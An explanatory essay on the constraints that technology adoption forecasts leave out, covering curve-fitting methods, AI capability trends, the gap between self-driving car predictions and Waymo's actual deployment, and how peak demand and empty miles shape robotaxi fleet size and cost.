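# Constraints that technology adoption forecasts leave out

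## How adoption forecasts are made and what a binding constraint is

A technology adoption forecast estimates how many people or organisations will use a new technology by some future date. Governments use these forecasts to plan power grids and roads, and companies use them to decide how large to build factories. Adoption means a person's or organisation's decision to use a technology, and also the share of people or organisations that have made that decision. Diffusion is the spread of adoption through an economy over time. Deployment means putting a working technology into real use at scale, so a demonstration does not count.

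Forecasters often extrapolate, which means they fit a line or curve to past data and extend it. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) reviews 25 studies that use this method and stresses that success depends on choosing a suitable curve. The data are usually about performance, cost or early sales, all of which reflect only the limits that have already mattered. Adoption often stalls on a limit that had not mattered before.

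### Extending a performance trend

Some forecasters plot a measure of what a machine can do and use its rate of improvement to estimate when the machine will be good enough. A current example is *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It measures an AI agent's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in human expert time, that the agent completes half the time. In a January update, METR (2026) put the doubling time of this horizon at about 196 days, or growth of roughly 3.6 times a year. At that rate, a two-hour horizon would grow to about seven hours in twelve months.

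The result is a date for a capability, and forecasting adoption from it takes a further step. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. The test tasks are mostly software work with clear success criteria, and they require none of the background knowledge an experienced employee has.

Long-range forecasters have often skipped this step. The programmer Dan Luu graded a list of predictions by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, which admirers had cited as 86% accurate, and scored it at 7%. This is one person's grading, and a more lenient judge would score it higher. Luu argues that Kurzweil looked at the shape of the curve and ignored the mechanism behind it. Kurzweil predicted that gains in computer speed would accelerate, when semiconductor engineers already expected that smaller transistors would stop bringing the gains they once had.

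### Extending a learning curve

A learning curve describes cost. Each time cumulative production doubles, unit cost falls by a roughly constant percentage. With c for unit cost, z for cumulative production, and c₀ and z₀ for their starting values, the formula is:

c = c₀ × (z / z₀)^(−α)

The exponent α determines the learning rate, which is the fraction by which cost falls each time cumulative production doubles. *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) defines this rate as 1 − 2^(−α). With α = 0.32 the learning rate is 20%, so a product that costs $100 after the first 1,000 units costs $80 after 2,000 and $64 after 4,000.

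Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested the relationship on 51 products and technologies. They forecast costs from past dates, using only the data available at the time, and compared the errors with those their theory predicted. The method worked reasonably well, but the errors grow quickly as forecasts reach further ahead. If production grows steadily, the expected squared error is proportional to τ + τ²/m, where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes in the data. For a forecast ten years ahead from five yearly changes, the sum is 10 + 20, so two thirds of the expected squared error comes from misjudging the slope and one third from future shocks.

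Adoption forecasters face a more basic difficulty, because a learning curve predicts cost from the quantity the world builds, and that quantity is what they want to know. In these tests, Lafond and colleagues followed common practice and used the true figures for later production, which a forecaster doesn't have. One way out is to find the date on which the new product becomes cheaper than the old one and suppose that buyers switch then. This assumes that price was the only thing stopping them.

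### Fitting an S-curve to early sales

The third kind of forecast works on adoption directly. New products tend to spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach a ceiling. The usual formula for this S-curve is the logistic:

N(t) = L / (1 + exp(−a(t − t₀)))

N is the number of adopters at time t, L is the ceiling, a is the initial growth rate, and t₀ is the midpoint, when adoption reaches half of L. With L = 10,000, a = 0.5 per year and t₀ = 10 years, there are about 760 adopters in year 5, 5,000 in year 10 and 9,240 in year 15.

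Early data contain very little information about L, because the early part of a logistic curve is almost indistinguishable from exponential growth. *Beyond S-curves* (2022) points out that early fits are too uncertain to be very useful, while late fits are reliable only after most of the development has happened. Similarly, *Integrated assessment modelling as a positive science* (2017) notes that a forecaster can determine the speed only with data from beyond the midpoint.

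According to Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, if data cover half the curve and each point is uncertain by 10%, the estimated ceiling is uncertain by 20% either way, at 95% confidence. He adds that fitting programs generally underestimate the ceiling. Van Den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models*, found the same bias in the Bass model, a relative of the logistic that separates people who adopt independently from people who imitate others. The fitted ceiling was often close to the number of adopters in the last period observed. Across twelve innovations, a 10% rise in observed adoption went with a rise of about 5% in the estimated size of the market, which makes the fitted ceiling a poor guide to where growth will stop.

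The dispute over AI performance shows the same weakness. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits a levelling-off curve to the data that METR fits with an exponential. It reports a closer match but acknowledges that the comparison is not rigorous, because its model has more parameters. METR replies that it has seen no slowing, and that when only the left side of a logistic curve is fitted, small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes". METR has the stronger argument, because an early fit cannot establish where a curve will level off. For the same reason, a good exponential fit cannot rule out a future ceiling.

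Many forecasters therefore choose the ceiling themselves. *Exponential Adoption of Battery Electric Cars* (2023) sets L equal to the whole car fleet. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026), which forecasts the spread of AI agents through US office work, assumes ceilings of 92% for the San Francisco Bay Area and 78% for New York. It also sets its growth rates by judgement, because the evidence it draws on implies anything from 0.13 to 2.1 a year. Raising the growth rate from 0.40 to 1.20 increases the share of Bay Area occupations that cross the paper's risk threshold by 2027 from 2.5% to 87.3%.

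Ceilings can also move. *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026) shows that home solar installations in Catalonia followed one logistic curve and then, from June 2016, a second with a much higher ceiling of about 118,600 installations. Growth is now slowing again, although roofs are still available, and the paper attributes the slowdown to regulation and social and economic conditions. L in the formula is a summary of whatever is holding adoption back at the time.

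### Binding and slack constraints

A binding constraint is the limit that holds adoption at its present level. Relaxing it would raise adoption, while relaxing any other constraint would not. A slack constraint exists but has no effect at the present scale. The terms come from the mathematics of optimisation, and *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) brought them into the study of poor countries' growth. The paper assigns each obstacle a multiplier, the gain from easing that obstacle slightly, which is zero if the obstacle does not bind. The size of an obstacle is therefore a bad guide to its importance. A country may tax foreign borrowing very heavily and gain almost nothing by abolishing the tax if it lacks projects worth investing in.

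The simplest model of adoption along these lines takes the smallest of several ceilings:

Adoption = min(demand, ceiling 1, ceiling 2, …)

Suppose riders in a city would fill 10,000 robotaxis, which are taxis with no human driver in the car. The city has issued permits for 6,000, the operator has staff to look after 3,000, and the depots can charge 2,000. The city therefore gets 2,000 robotaxis, and doubling the permits would not add any. Doubling charging capacity to 4,000 cars would add only 1,000, because staffing would then become the binding constraint. A forecaster who assumes one constraint will be removed still has to work out which one would limit adoption next.

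Chargers are a complement, something else that must be present for the technology to be useful. The table compares this city with an otherwise identical one whose depots can charge 6,000 cars. The comparison assumes that demand grows along the logistic curve given earlier, and it leaves out permits and staff.

| Year | Cars that riders would fill | Cars in service, chargers for 2,000 | Cars in service, chargers for 6,000 |
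|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| 4 | 474 | 474 | 474 |
| 6 | 1,192 | 1,192 | 1,192 |
| 8 | 2,689 | 2,000 | 2,689 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| 12 | 7,311 | 2,000 | 6,000 |

Through year 6 the two cities have identical records. A forecaster who fits a curve to those records must make the same forecast for both cities, and for year 10 it will be two and a half times too high in one of them. Better software or weekly data would not help, because any charging limit above 1,192 cars is equally consistent with the first six years. The record gives only a lower bound on the limit. A pilot project can likewise run smoothly and still be a poor basis for a forecast, because at pilot scale nearly every constraint outside the machine itself is slack. Modis concedes that an S-curve forecast covers only the types of event that occurred within the period of the data.

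Real limits take hold more gradually than the model's, with prices rising and queues forming as a limit approaches. *Innovation Diffusion in the Presence of Supply Restrictions* adds supply limits to the Bass model and applies it to new telephones in Israel. In *Managing Demand and Sales Dynamics in New Product Diffusion Under Supply Constraint*, customers who cannot get the product may give up, and while they wait they do not recommend it to anyone. A shortage can therefore reduce later demand as well as current sales. A model that simply caps adoption at the limit omits this effect.

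A binding constraint shows up in prices and waiting lists sooner than in adoption figures. Santos and Hani (2021), in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, list four signs that a constraint binds, and all four apply to technology. The scarce input has a high price, more of it brings more growth, people spend money to get around the shortage, and the users who need least of it do best. An operator who installs generators because the grid connection is late shows the third sign. These signs can be observed only where the constraint already binds. If it does not yet bind anywhere, the forecaster has to multiply the amount of each complement that one unit of the technology needs by the number of units in the forecast, then compare the result with the supply that will exist by that date.

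### Four ways to mishandle a constraint

Forecasters go wrong with constraints in four distinct ways.

- They leave the constraint out. In *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, judges tie for the highest exposure score of any occupation, because the model has no term for the constitutional protections of their office, as the paper itself notes.
- They make the forecast conditional on the constraint being solved. The think tank RethinkX, in its 2017 forecast of a rapid switch to robotaxis, counted the years from the date of regulatory approval.
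- They include the constraint at too favourable a value. A fleet plan would do this if it put empty miles, the miles a robotaxi drives with no passenger aboard, at 10% of the total when 40% was realistic.
- They include the constraint as fixed when it can move. The International Energy Agency's scenarios are the standard case, and *Beyond 2050* (2025) notes that they consistently underestimated the growth of solar power.

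Forecasts that leave out a constraint, or assume too favourable a value for it, predict adoption that is too fast. An omission is harder to catch, because anyone can compare an assumed value with operating data, but noticing a missing constraint takes knowledge of the industry. A conditional forecast may be correct as worded and still mislead readers who remember only the date. Treating a movable limit as fixed makes a forecast too slow, and forecasters who have just resolved to take constraints seriously are especially likely to make this mistake.

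### Technical and non-technical limits

A limit on adoption is technical when the machine cannot yet do the job, and non-technical when it can but something else holds adoption back, such as a rule, a missing complement, a shortage of workers or a lack of interest among users. A rough test is to imagine keeping the machine as it is today and changing everything around it. If adoption would rise, the limit is at least partly non-technical. In *Not even wrong*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans asks for a theory of what would have to change in the engineering and another of what would have to change in people's behaviour, since a product can become cheap and good and still find few users.

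A constraint can be both technical and regulatory when someone other than the user sets the standard. Suppose a self-driving car has a serious failure once every million miles, which riders would accept, but the regulator allows only one every ten million. Either a safer car or a looser rule would raise adoption, so classifying the constraint as only technical or only regulatory leaves out one way to remove it.

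Regulators who ask for more evidence than customers do are partly responding to failures that stay hidden until deployment. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases once hospitals were using it. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

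Safety limits also slow technical progress. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars improve by driving, since each improvement lets them drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data. Because safety restricted how far each round could expand on the last, the process took more than two decades. Part of the apparent slowness of the technology therefore came from limits on where and how much the cars could drive.

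## Self-driving car forecasts: how much of the error was technical

Carmakers, researchers and government agencies have published dates for self-driving cars for decades. In *Building on the Past to Help Prepare the Workforce for the Future*, Agrawal, Schuster and colleagues gathered the dates that applied to the United States and checked them against events up to September 2022. None of the forecasts of mass deployment had come true. The comparison doesn't show whether the technology was late or whether the cars worked and something else held them back.

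### What forecasters predicted

Agrawal and colleagues searched three databases of journal articles and one of transport reports. They found 2,421 items and read 633 of them in full. A hundred gave a date for self-driving passenger cars, but most had taken it from another publication, so the researchers traced the dates to their original sources. They ended up with 43 sources containing 67 original predictions. Six of these were about an older idea, automated highways that would help control the cars. The researchers also listed 36 predictions by companies from press reports and announcements, but acknowledge that this search was less thorough.

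The table shows how far ahead the predicted dates were. It uses the earlier date when a source gave a range and leaves out the automated highways.

| Forecaster and subject | Predictions | Median years ahead | Mean years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published sources: technology ready | 8 | 5.5 | 6.4 |
| Published sources: on sale or in service | 27 | 6 | 7.9 |
| Companies: technology ready | 6 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
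| Companies: private cars on the market | 20 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| Companies: taxi and delivery services | 10 | 3.5 | 4.6 |

Overall, the median forecast was four years for companies and six for published sources, most of which came from research organisations and government agencies. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the two differed because companies had a financial interest in predicting early dates, while outsiders lacked current information about the technology and relied on how earlier products had spread.

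The forecast dates also depended on how much the car had to do. Engineers use "level 4" for a car that needs no driver within a limited area and in suitable conditions, and "level 5" for one that can drive anywhere. The median published forecast put level 4 cars on the market in 5 years and level 5 cars in 13, and the level 5 forecasts ranged from 8 to 28 years.

Forecasts of market share varied more. Most predicted that self-driving cars would make up 10–25% of all cars by 2030 and more than half by 2050. A 2018 study predicted 20% by 2028. Another gave a range of 15% to 100% for 2050.

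The finding that no prediction had come true rests mainly on the company predictions. By September 2022, 23 of the 36 had missed their dates, and nearly all the others were not yet due. A review in 2022 could not have tested 23 of the 26 market-share predictions, because they start in 2028 or later.

### RethinkX's forecast and Waymo's minivans

In one of the boldest of these predictions, RethinkX founders Tony Seba and James Arbib forecast in 2017 that fleet-owned self-driving electric cars would account for 95% of US passenger miles within ten years of regulatory approval. Agrawal and colleagues list the forecast under 2031.

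The argument starts from cost per mile. Electric cars are cheap to run, a robotaxi has no driver to pay, and a car in use all day spreads its purchase price over more miles. For example, the purchase price of a $50,000 car comes to 33 cents a mile over 150,000 miles, but 10 cents a mile over 500,000. Seba and Arbib concluded that a ride would cost between a quarter and a tenth as much per mile as buying and running a new car, and that most households would therefore stop owning cars.

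RethinkX defended the forecast in 2025 in *From Prediction to Reality*, an article by Libby, a colleague of the two founders. Libby points out that no robotaxi service existed in 2017. Critics had said that the cars could not handle left turns, would always need a safety driver and would always cost too much to license. Services have since launched, starting in large cities as the forecast said, and Libby describes their growth as exponential. He thinks anyone who doubts the effect on carmakers now has to explain why.

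This is a fair defence of the forecast's direction, but it does not address the speed. Libby gives no figure for the share of passenger miles, which Seba and Arbib predicted. The deadline is also hard to determine because the ten years run from approval. If they began in 2022, when California let two companies charge for rides in parts of the San Francisco area, they end in 2032. If approval means nationwide approval, the ten years have not begun, and the forecast cannot yet be wrong.

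Companies made large plans based on similar expectations. In 2018 Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, agreed with Fiat Chrysler to buy up to 62,000 minivans for its taxi service. Waymo had not promised to buy them all, but its managers apparently thought a fleet of that scale was worth preparing for.

### Robotaxis in late 2026

Waymo now has about 4,000 cars of all types, or 6% of that number. It reportedly plans to reach 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Collins, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*) and 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). The 2026 target looks unlikely, since recall filings from November cover 4,488 cars (FutureSearch, 2026, *Waymo weekly paid rides Q4 2026*).

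At the end of October, Hong (2026) reported in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* that Waymo's service operated in 15 US cities. It operated in five at the start of the year.

The best ride figures come from California, where companies must report to the state. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 357,000 a week, 50% more than a year earlier. National figures are older or less certain. Waymo (2026) reported more than 400,000 rides a week in February, and FutureSearch estimates 550,000 to 700,000 for the autumn.

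A rough check supports the upper part of that range. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles. At those fleet sizes, each California car gives about 170 rides a week. If the other roughly 1,900 cars were equally busy, the national total would be about 680,000 rides a week, but cars in newly opened cities are probably less busy.

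Waymo rides in California averaged 4.25 miles in the third quarter. If that holds nationally, Waymo carries passengers for 120 to 155 million miles a year. Americans drive roughly three trillion miles a year in cars and light trucks. Assuming that a robotaxi carries about as many people as a private car, Waymo's share of passenger miles is about 0.005%. Including its US rivals would hardly change this, judging by their size at the start of 2026, when Zoox was giving free rides in parts of two cities and Tesla had a few dozen cars in Austin with an employee aboard.

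The forecast that 20% of all cars would be self-driving by 2028 cannot come true either. That would be about 50 million vehicles, and Waymo plans to have 20,000 at the start of that year.

### The case that the technology was late

Many people who got self-driving cars wrong blame their own misreading of the technology. In *Getting it wrong on self-driving vehicles* (2021), the economist John Quiggin explains why he had written enthusiastically about the cars a few years earlier. Successful trials in the desert had convinced him that computing had finally transformed transport, when engineers had solved only the easiest part of the problem. He also admits to wishful thinking, since he was approaching old age and had never much liked driving, and he kept defending his position after readers raised objections that turned out to be sound.

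Rare situations were the hard part. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, describes one outside his house in San Francisco. A delivery truck had stopped on a steep, narrow street with a nine-foot load sticking out past its side. An empty Waymo came down the hill and tried to squeeze past. Brooks walked towards it until it backed away, but it tried twice more. He thinks any human driver would have understood the situation and turned round.

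A larger failure came on December 20, 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker. So many requests arrived at once that replies were slow, and stopped cars blocked intersections. The cars still got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo could have reduced the delays with better software or more staff, so this failure was only partly technical.

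Brooks, a roboticist, published predictions with target dates in January 2018 and has scored them every year since. He also keeps a chart of twenty predictions that industry executives made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and he reports that none of those has come true.

The technical explanation is most convincing for cars that people would own. Thirteen of the 23 missed company predictions in the review concerned private cars. An owner expects to drive anywhere, while a taxi company can keep its cars inside a familiar area. Driving anywhere requires something close to level 5, and according to Brooks nobody claimed to have reached that level by the start of 2026. Nobody had a driverless family car to sell in 2020, so looser rules or more chargers would not have put one on sale.

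### The case that other limits held back a working system

For taxis the technical delay was shorter. Waymo began carrying passengers in Phoenix with nobody at the wheel in 2020, about when many companies had said such services would start. Phoenix is an easy place to drive, so this did not prove that the cars could drive themselves elsewhere. But by the start of 2025, Brooks accepted that Waymo's San Francisco service appeared able to pick people up and drop them off anywhere within its area, which he had predicted for 2032 at the earliest. He does not give Waymo full credit, because remote staff still help the cars.

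Brooks predicted the spread of the service more accurately. He expected driverless taxis to reach ten major US cities no earlier than 2025, and 50 of the 100 largest no earlier than 2028. Waymo reached its tenth city in February 2026. With 15 cities open and 15 more on its list, it is very unlikely to have 50 by the start of 2028. Brooks underestimated the technology but was about right on deployment. His record looks a little better than it should, because a "no earlier than" prediction cannot fail by being too early. But if technology had been the only limit, expecting it too late should have made him expect the spread too late as well.

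One way to estimate how much of the error was technical is to imagine that the technology had arrived sooner. The table starts from the current share of 0.005% and applies three growth rates from Waymo's recent record. The third column projects forward to late 2031, roughly when RethinkX's ten years end. The last column assumes that today's service already existed in late 2021, which removes five years of technical delay.

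| Growth per year | Source of the rate | Share of US passenger miles in late 2031 | Share in late 2031 with a five-year head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | California rides, year to September 2026 | 0.04% | 0.3% |
| 100% | Waymo's fleet, May 2025 to October 2026 | 0.2% | 5% |
| 200% | Waymo's rides in 2025 | 1.2% | Above 95% |

Technical delay can explain RethinkX's error only if Waymo could have repeated its 2025 growth rate for nine years in a row. At either of the slower rates in the table, most of the error remains even with the head start. The table favors the forecast because it sets no limit on growth.

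Phoenix gives more direct evidence because the cars have worked there longest, and a technical limit should therefore matter least. The August 2025 figures below are estimates that Brooks quotes, and the September 2026 figures come from Bloomberg, so small differences between them mean little.

| City | Waymo cars, August 2025 | Waymo cars, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 800 | over 1,200 |
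| Los Angeles | 500 | over 900 |
| Phoenix | 400 | over 500 |
| Austin | 100 | over 300 |
| Atlanta | 36 | over 200 |

Six years after driverless service began, Waymo has just over 500 cars in a metropolitan area of about five million people, and that fleet has grown more slowly than those in the other four cities. Either too few people there want rides at the current price, or Waymo has too few cars and earns more by sending them elsewhere, and neither of these is a problem with the cars' ability to drive.

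Price may be the most important of these limits, and RethinkX's argument depended on it. Brooks put Waymo's revenue at about $350 million a year around the time it was giving 400,000 rides a week. That is roughly $17 a ride, or $4 a mile, several times what it costs most Americans to drive their own car. Cutting fares will be difficult while the business loses money. Hong reports that the Alphabet division containing Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million, though the division includes other businesses and Waymo is spending heavily on expansion.

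Waiting times suggest that cars have been scarce even at these fares. Brooks usually waits longer for a Waymo than for an Uber. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people had signed up before Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. But nearly half of Waymo's miles in California last quarter were empty, which could mean that the fleet has outgrown demand.

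Agrawal and colleagues list further barriers, including differing state laws, a shortage of skilled workers and public distrust. They consider the lack of consistent regulation the most serious.

Money has also been a limit, and technical failures helped cause the shortage. Uber and Lyft sold their self-driving divisions during the pandemic, and Ford gave up on its programme in 2022. General Motors' Cruise was ahead of Waymo in San Francisco until one of its cars dragged a pedestrian who had just been hit by another vehicle. Brooks notes that Cruise was not fully open about its safety problems. General Motors suspended the service in late 2023 and closed it a year later. The accident was a technical failure, but its largest effect on adoption came through lost trust and withdrawn investment.

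### How optimistic informed forecasters were

Paul Christiano (2023), an AI safety researcher, disputes the common memory that everyone was wildly optimistic about self-driving cars. In early 2016 he bet at even odds that self-driving taxis would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. He made about a dozen similar bets because almost everyone he talked to disagreed. He put the probability at 60%, while three people who worked on the cars told him that even 50% seemed crazy. He thinks the impression of wild optimism comes from company valuations, vague headlines and Elon Musk's statements. High valuations are weak evidence that people expected success, since investors may reasonably back a project that will probably fail if success would pay enough.

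Christiano's sample and the published record are biased in opposite directions. The sample overrepresents sceptics, because people who bet against a forecast already doubt it. The published record leaves out people who thought the question too uncertain to answer, because Agrawal and colleagues could include only sources that gave a date. The 23 missed company predictions still show that Musk was not the only optimist, since Ford, BMW, Nissan, Volvo and Honda all missed dates. Christiano is probably right about engineers' private opinions, but public statements gave a different impression.

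He lost his bets by less than the failure of the market-share forecasts might suggest. According to a headline on Fintool, a financial data site, Waymo expanded to ten US cities in late February 2026, two years and seven months after his deadline. He had allowed about seven and a half years, and it took about ten. In the comments on his 2023 post, he gave a new median of two and a half years for ten of the fifty largest cities. That pointed to January 2026, which was about a month too early, or slightly more if one of Waymo's ten cities was not among the fifty largest. Driverless taxis were already running when he made this second forecast, so he only had to predict how fast they would spread.

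Looking back, Christiano would have given his original bet a 30–40% chance, and he considers 10% about as unreasonable as 60%. Better technology would have brought self-driving cars to the tenth city sooner, and the pandemic seriously set back ride-hailing. He also says he underestimated the distance between a system that performs well and one that is good enough to use.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

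The delay between launching a self-driving service in the first city and in the tenth helps show how much of the forecast error was technical. If the main obstacle was general driving ability, the first city should take a long time and the others should follow quickly, because most of that ability carries over from one city to the next. If the obstacles were permits, vehicles and money, each new city should be slow even after the service works in the first.

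Waymo's record doesn't clearly support either account. It started service in its first city in 2020, or in 2022 by Christiano's stricter standard, and reached its tenth about four to five and a half years later. It added the next five in eight months. Better software could explain the acceleration, but so could the $16 billion Waymo raised in February 2026, and investors may have provided that money because the software had improved.

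Two dates for each city would be more informative than one: the date the cars begin driving there with nobody aboard, and the date the public can ride. The time before the first date is spent mostly on technical work, though some states also require a permit for testing. The time between the two dates is spent largely on permits, depots and building up a fleet. If the first interval shrinks with each new city while the second stays the same, technology has stopped being the binding constraint.

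Service interruptions also help show what limits ridership, because they change one limit at a time. In 2026 Waymo took its cars off freeways for more than two months, until the end of July. According to Hubbard's figures, weekly rides in California fell from 330,400 in April to about 288,000 in July and August, then rose to 357,000 in September as freeway access returned. This suggests that restrictions on where the cars could drive were limiting ridership even in Waymo's largest markets. Summer may also have reduced demand, and the fleet was growing throughout. FutureSearch reports a second interruption, beginning in November after California's motor vehicle department restricted Waymo's freeway driving. If rides fall again while the fleet keeps growing, the season will be a much less likely explanation for the summer dip.

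## Peak demand: sizing fleets and grids for the busiest hour

A taxi company has to buy enough cars for the busiest hour it wants to serve, but it earns fares over the whole day. Similarly, power companies need enough plants and lines for the highest demand of the year, called the peak load, but they recover the cost by selling electricity in every hour. A forecast of yearly passenger miles or kilowatt-hours can therefore be right about the total and still be badly wrong about how much equipment is needed.

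### How many cars a city needs

Fleet size depends on the number of trips in the busiest hour, the time each trip occupies a car, and the share of cars available for work:

Fleet = (peak trips per hour × minutes per trip ÷ 60) ÷ share of cars available

The minutes include empty driving to the next rider. The share available leaves out cars that are charging or in the workshop.

Platform Aeronaut's *AV Rideshare Fleet Sizing*, an industry newsletter's model of robotaxi economics, gives plausible values for San Francisco. A ride takes 23.5 minutes and a car completes about two an hour, so each trip occupies a car for roughly 30 minutes. If a city has 20,000 trips in its busiest hour, 10,000 cars are in use at any moment in that hour. If 90% of the fleet is available, the company needs about 11,100 cars.

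If 8% of the day's trips fall in the busiest hour, the city has 250,000 trips a day, or 22.5 per car. That is close to the 24 or so a day that Waymo's California cars seem to complete. If riders spread the same trips evenly over 24 hours, about 5,800 cars would be enough, each giving 43 rides a day. At the same fares, the company would earn the same revenue with roughly half the cars. A thousand extra trips in the busiest hour would require about 560 more cars, while a thousand extra at 3 a.m. would require none.

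A company can also leave part of the peak unserved. In Platform Aeronaut's model, the most profitable fleet for the San Francisco Bay Area has about 13,600 cars and covers 98–99% of demand. Additional cars would sit idle most of the day and push fares down. The model assumes robotaxis win 20% of a market of 2.5 trips per person per day, which Platform Aeronaut acknowledges is far above today's level.

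Truslow and Higgins, of the Eno Center for Transportation, expect companies to size their fleets much further below peak demand. Robotaxis are expensive, so their owners want to keep them busy around the clock, and demand jumps on weekend nights and in bad weather as well as at rush hour. Higher fares bring more human drivers onto Uber, but they don't add cars to a robotaxi fleet, so they can only discourage riders. Truslow and Higgins therefore expect human drivers to keep covering the peaks. They note that Waymo charges more than its rivals in San Francisco and that the gap is widest at rush hour. Lyft funded their research and would benefit if human drivers kept this role. But the fixed size of a robotaxi fleet is hard to dispute, and it is an obstacle to replacing every car even if robotaxis are cheaper per mile.

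### RethinkX's answer on rush hour

In *How many cars do we actually need?*, RethinkX replied to the rush-hour objection to its forecast that robotaxis would take over nearly all US car travel. In its scenario, 26 million robotaxis replace 232 million cars, or about one for every nine. RethinkX points out that commuting makes up only 18% of trips and 28% of vehicle miles, and that travel is spread more evenly over the day than most people think. It expects surge pricing to move some trips out of the peak, people who can work remotely or during the ride to travel at quieter times, and more riders to share cars.

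A rough calculation shows how much this answer depends on sharing. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that takes 100 billion hours, so on average about 11.4 million cars are moving at once. If that number doubles in the busiest hour and robotaxis do 95% of the driving, 21.7 million robotaxis will be carrying passengers. If 10% of robotaxi driving is empty and 90% of the fleet is available, the country needs about 27 million robotaxis, almost exactly RethinkX's figure.

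RethinkX also expects passenger miles to rise by 50% by 2030 while vehicle miles stay nearly constant, so the average car would have to carry about 50% more people. If riders share rides no more than they do now, the same calculation gives 40 million cars. The true requirement would be higher, because cities reach their peaks at different times and a spare car in Phoenix can't serve riders in Boston.

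The research that RethinkX cites makes similar assumptions. In one simulation, Lisbon could manage with 3% of its current vehicles, but shared rides cut vehicle miles by 37%. Lisbon is also denser than most American cities. Most other studies found that one robotaxi could replace 5 to 11 cars.

Brad Templeton (2018), in *Surges and fleets, and whether your robotaxi ride will be cheap*, considered tenfold reductions in the number of cars ridiculous. He estimated a reduction of about fourfold, from 232 million cars to 58 million robotaxis, because about 25% of cars are in motion at the peak. His fleet is more than twice the size of RethinkX's. The calculation above implies that only about 9% of cars are in motion nationally, so his 25% looks too high. His fleet estimate may still be closer to the truth than RethinkX's, because a fleet also needs idle cars spread around the city, and he notes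 that waiting times depend on how close together those cars are.

Templeton worries less about the cost of a large fleet. Cars wear out mainly by the mile, so a 20% bigger fleet lasts about 20% longer, and the company pays extra only for interest and parking. He puts each at about $600 a year for a $20,000 car. That assumption is favourable, since interest alone on an $80,000 car financed at 7% would be $5,600 a year.

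For the same reason, Templeton doubts that fares will fall much at quiet times. A car that lasts 300,000 miles earns $150,000 at 50 cents a mile. If its owner sells 50,000 of those miles at 30 cents to fill quiet hours, it earns $140,000 and wears out a year sooner, which saves only about $1,200 in interest and parking. Platform Aeronaut concludes the opposite, that robotaxis can make money only with steep off-peak discounts. The disagreement depends largely on whether a car loses value with miles or with years. Templeton concedes that cars become obsolete with years, which favours discounts while the technology is changing quickly.

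Surge pricing may well reduce rush-hour demand, but it also gives commuters who face a high fare every morning a good reason to keep their cars, a problem RethinkX's answer doesn't address. Truslow and Higgins report that owning a car tends to be cheaper than paying per ride for households that travel more than about 6,000 miles a year. RethinkX's forecast depends on many of these households giving up their cars.

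### Empty miles and the cost of a ride

Rush-hour traffic also flows mostly in one direction. RethinkX mentions this to explain why roads seem fuller than they are, but it is a problem for fleets because a car that takes one commuter downtown often has to drive back empty for the next. RethinkX cites research that puts empty miles at 3–14% once software can predict demand, and acknowledges that the subject needs more work.

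Waymo's cars in California do far worse. According to Hubbard, 47.9% of their miles in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% in the second. Other figures in the same filing are consistent with this. The cars drove 33.3 million miles, of which 4.08 million rides averaging 4.25 miles account for 17.3 million.

Empty miles raise the cost of every ride. If a car costs c per mile to run and a share e of its miles are empty, only 1 − e of each mile carries a passenger:

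Cost per passenger mile = c / (1 − e)

Increasing e from 10% to 47.9% raises the cost by 73% (0.9 ÷ 0.521 = 1.73). The table uses an assumed running cost of 50 cents a mile and applies each empty share to the city described earlier, with 20,000 trips in its busiest hour.

| Empty share of driving | Cost per passenger mile | Minutes per trip, including empty driving | Cars needed |
|---|---|---|---|
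| 10% | 56 cents | 26 | 9,700 |
| 25% | 67 cents | 31 | 11,600 |
| 41.1% | 85 cents | 40 | 14,800 |
| 47.9% | 96 cents | 45 | 16,700 |

The cost column is more reliable than the fleet column. Tyres, energy and remote help depend on miles, though some costs, such as cleaning, depend more on rides. Hubbard found that Waymo's staff assisted the cars 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in both quarters, although the number of rides fell. The fleet column assumes that cars drive empty as much at rush hour as at other times, so it probably overstates the number of cars needed. A car circling without an assignment at 11 p.m. adds to the yearly empty share but is still available for the morning peak.

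RethinkX therefore considered the peak but made favourable assumptions about it. With 47.9% of driving empty and the other assumptions unchanged, the national calculation gives up to 46 million robotaxis, compared with 27 million at 10%. The price would also rise substantially, but that alone would not defeat the forecast. If RethinkX's cost estimate assumed about 10% empty driving, the cost of a ride would rise by 73%, from 10–25% of the cost per mile of owning a new car to 17–43%. Riding would still be cheaper than owning, and Waymo's present fares are a larger obstacle to the forecast.

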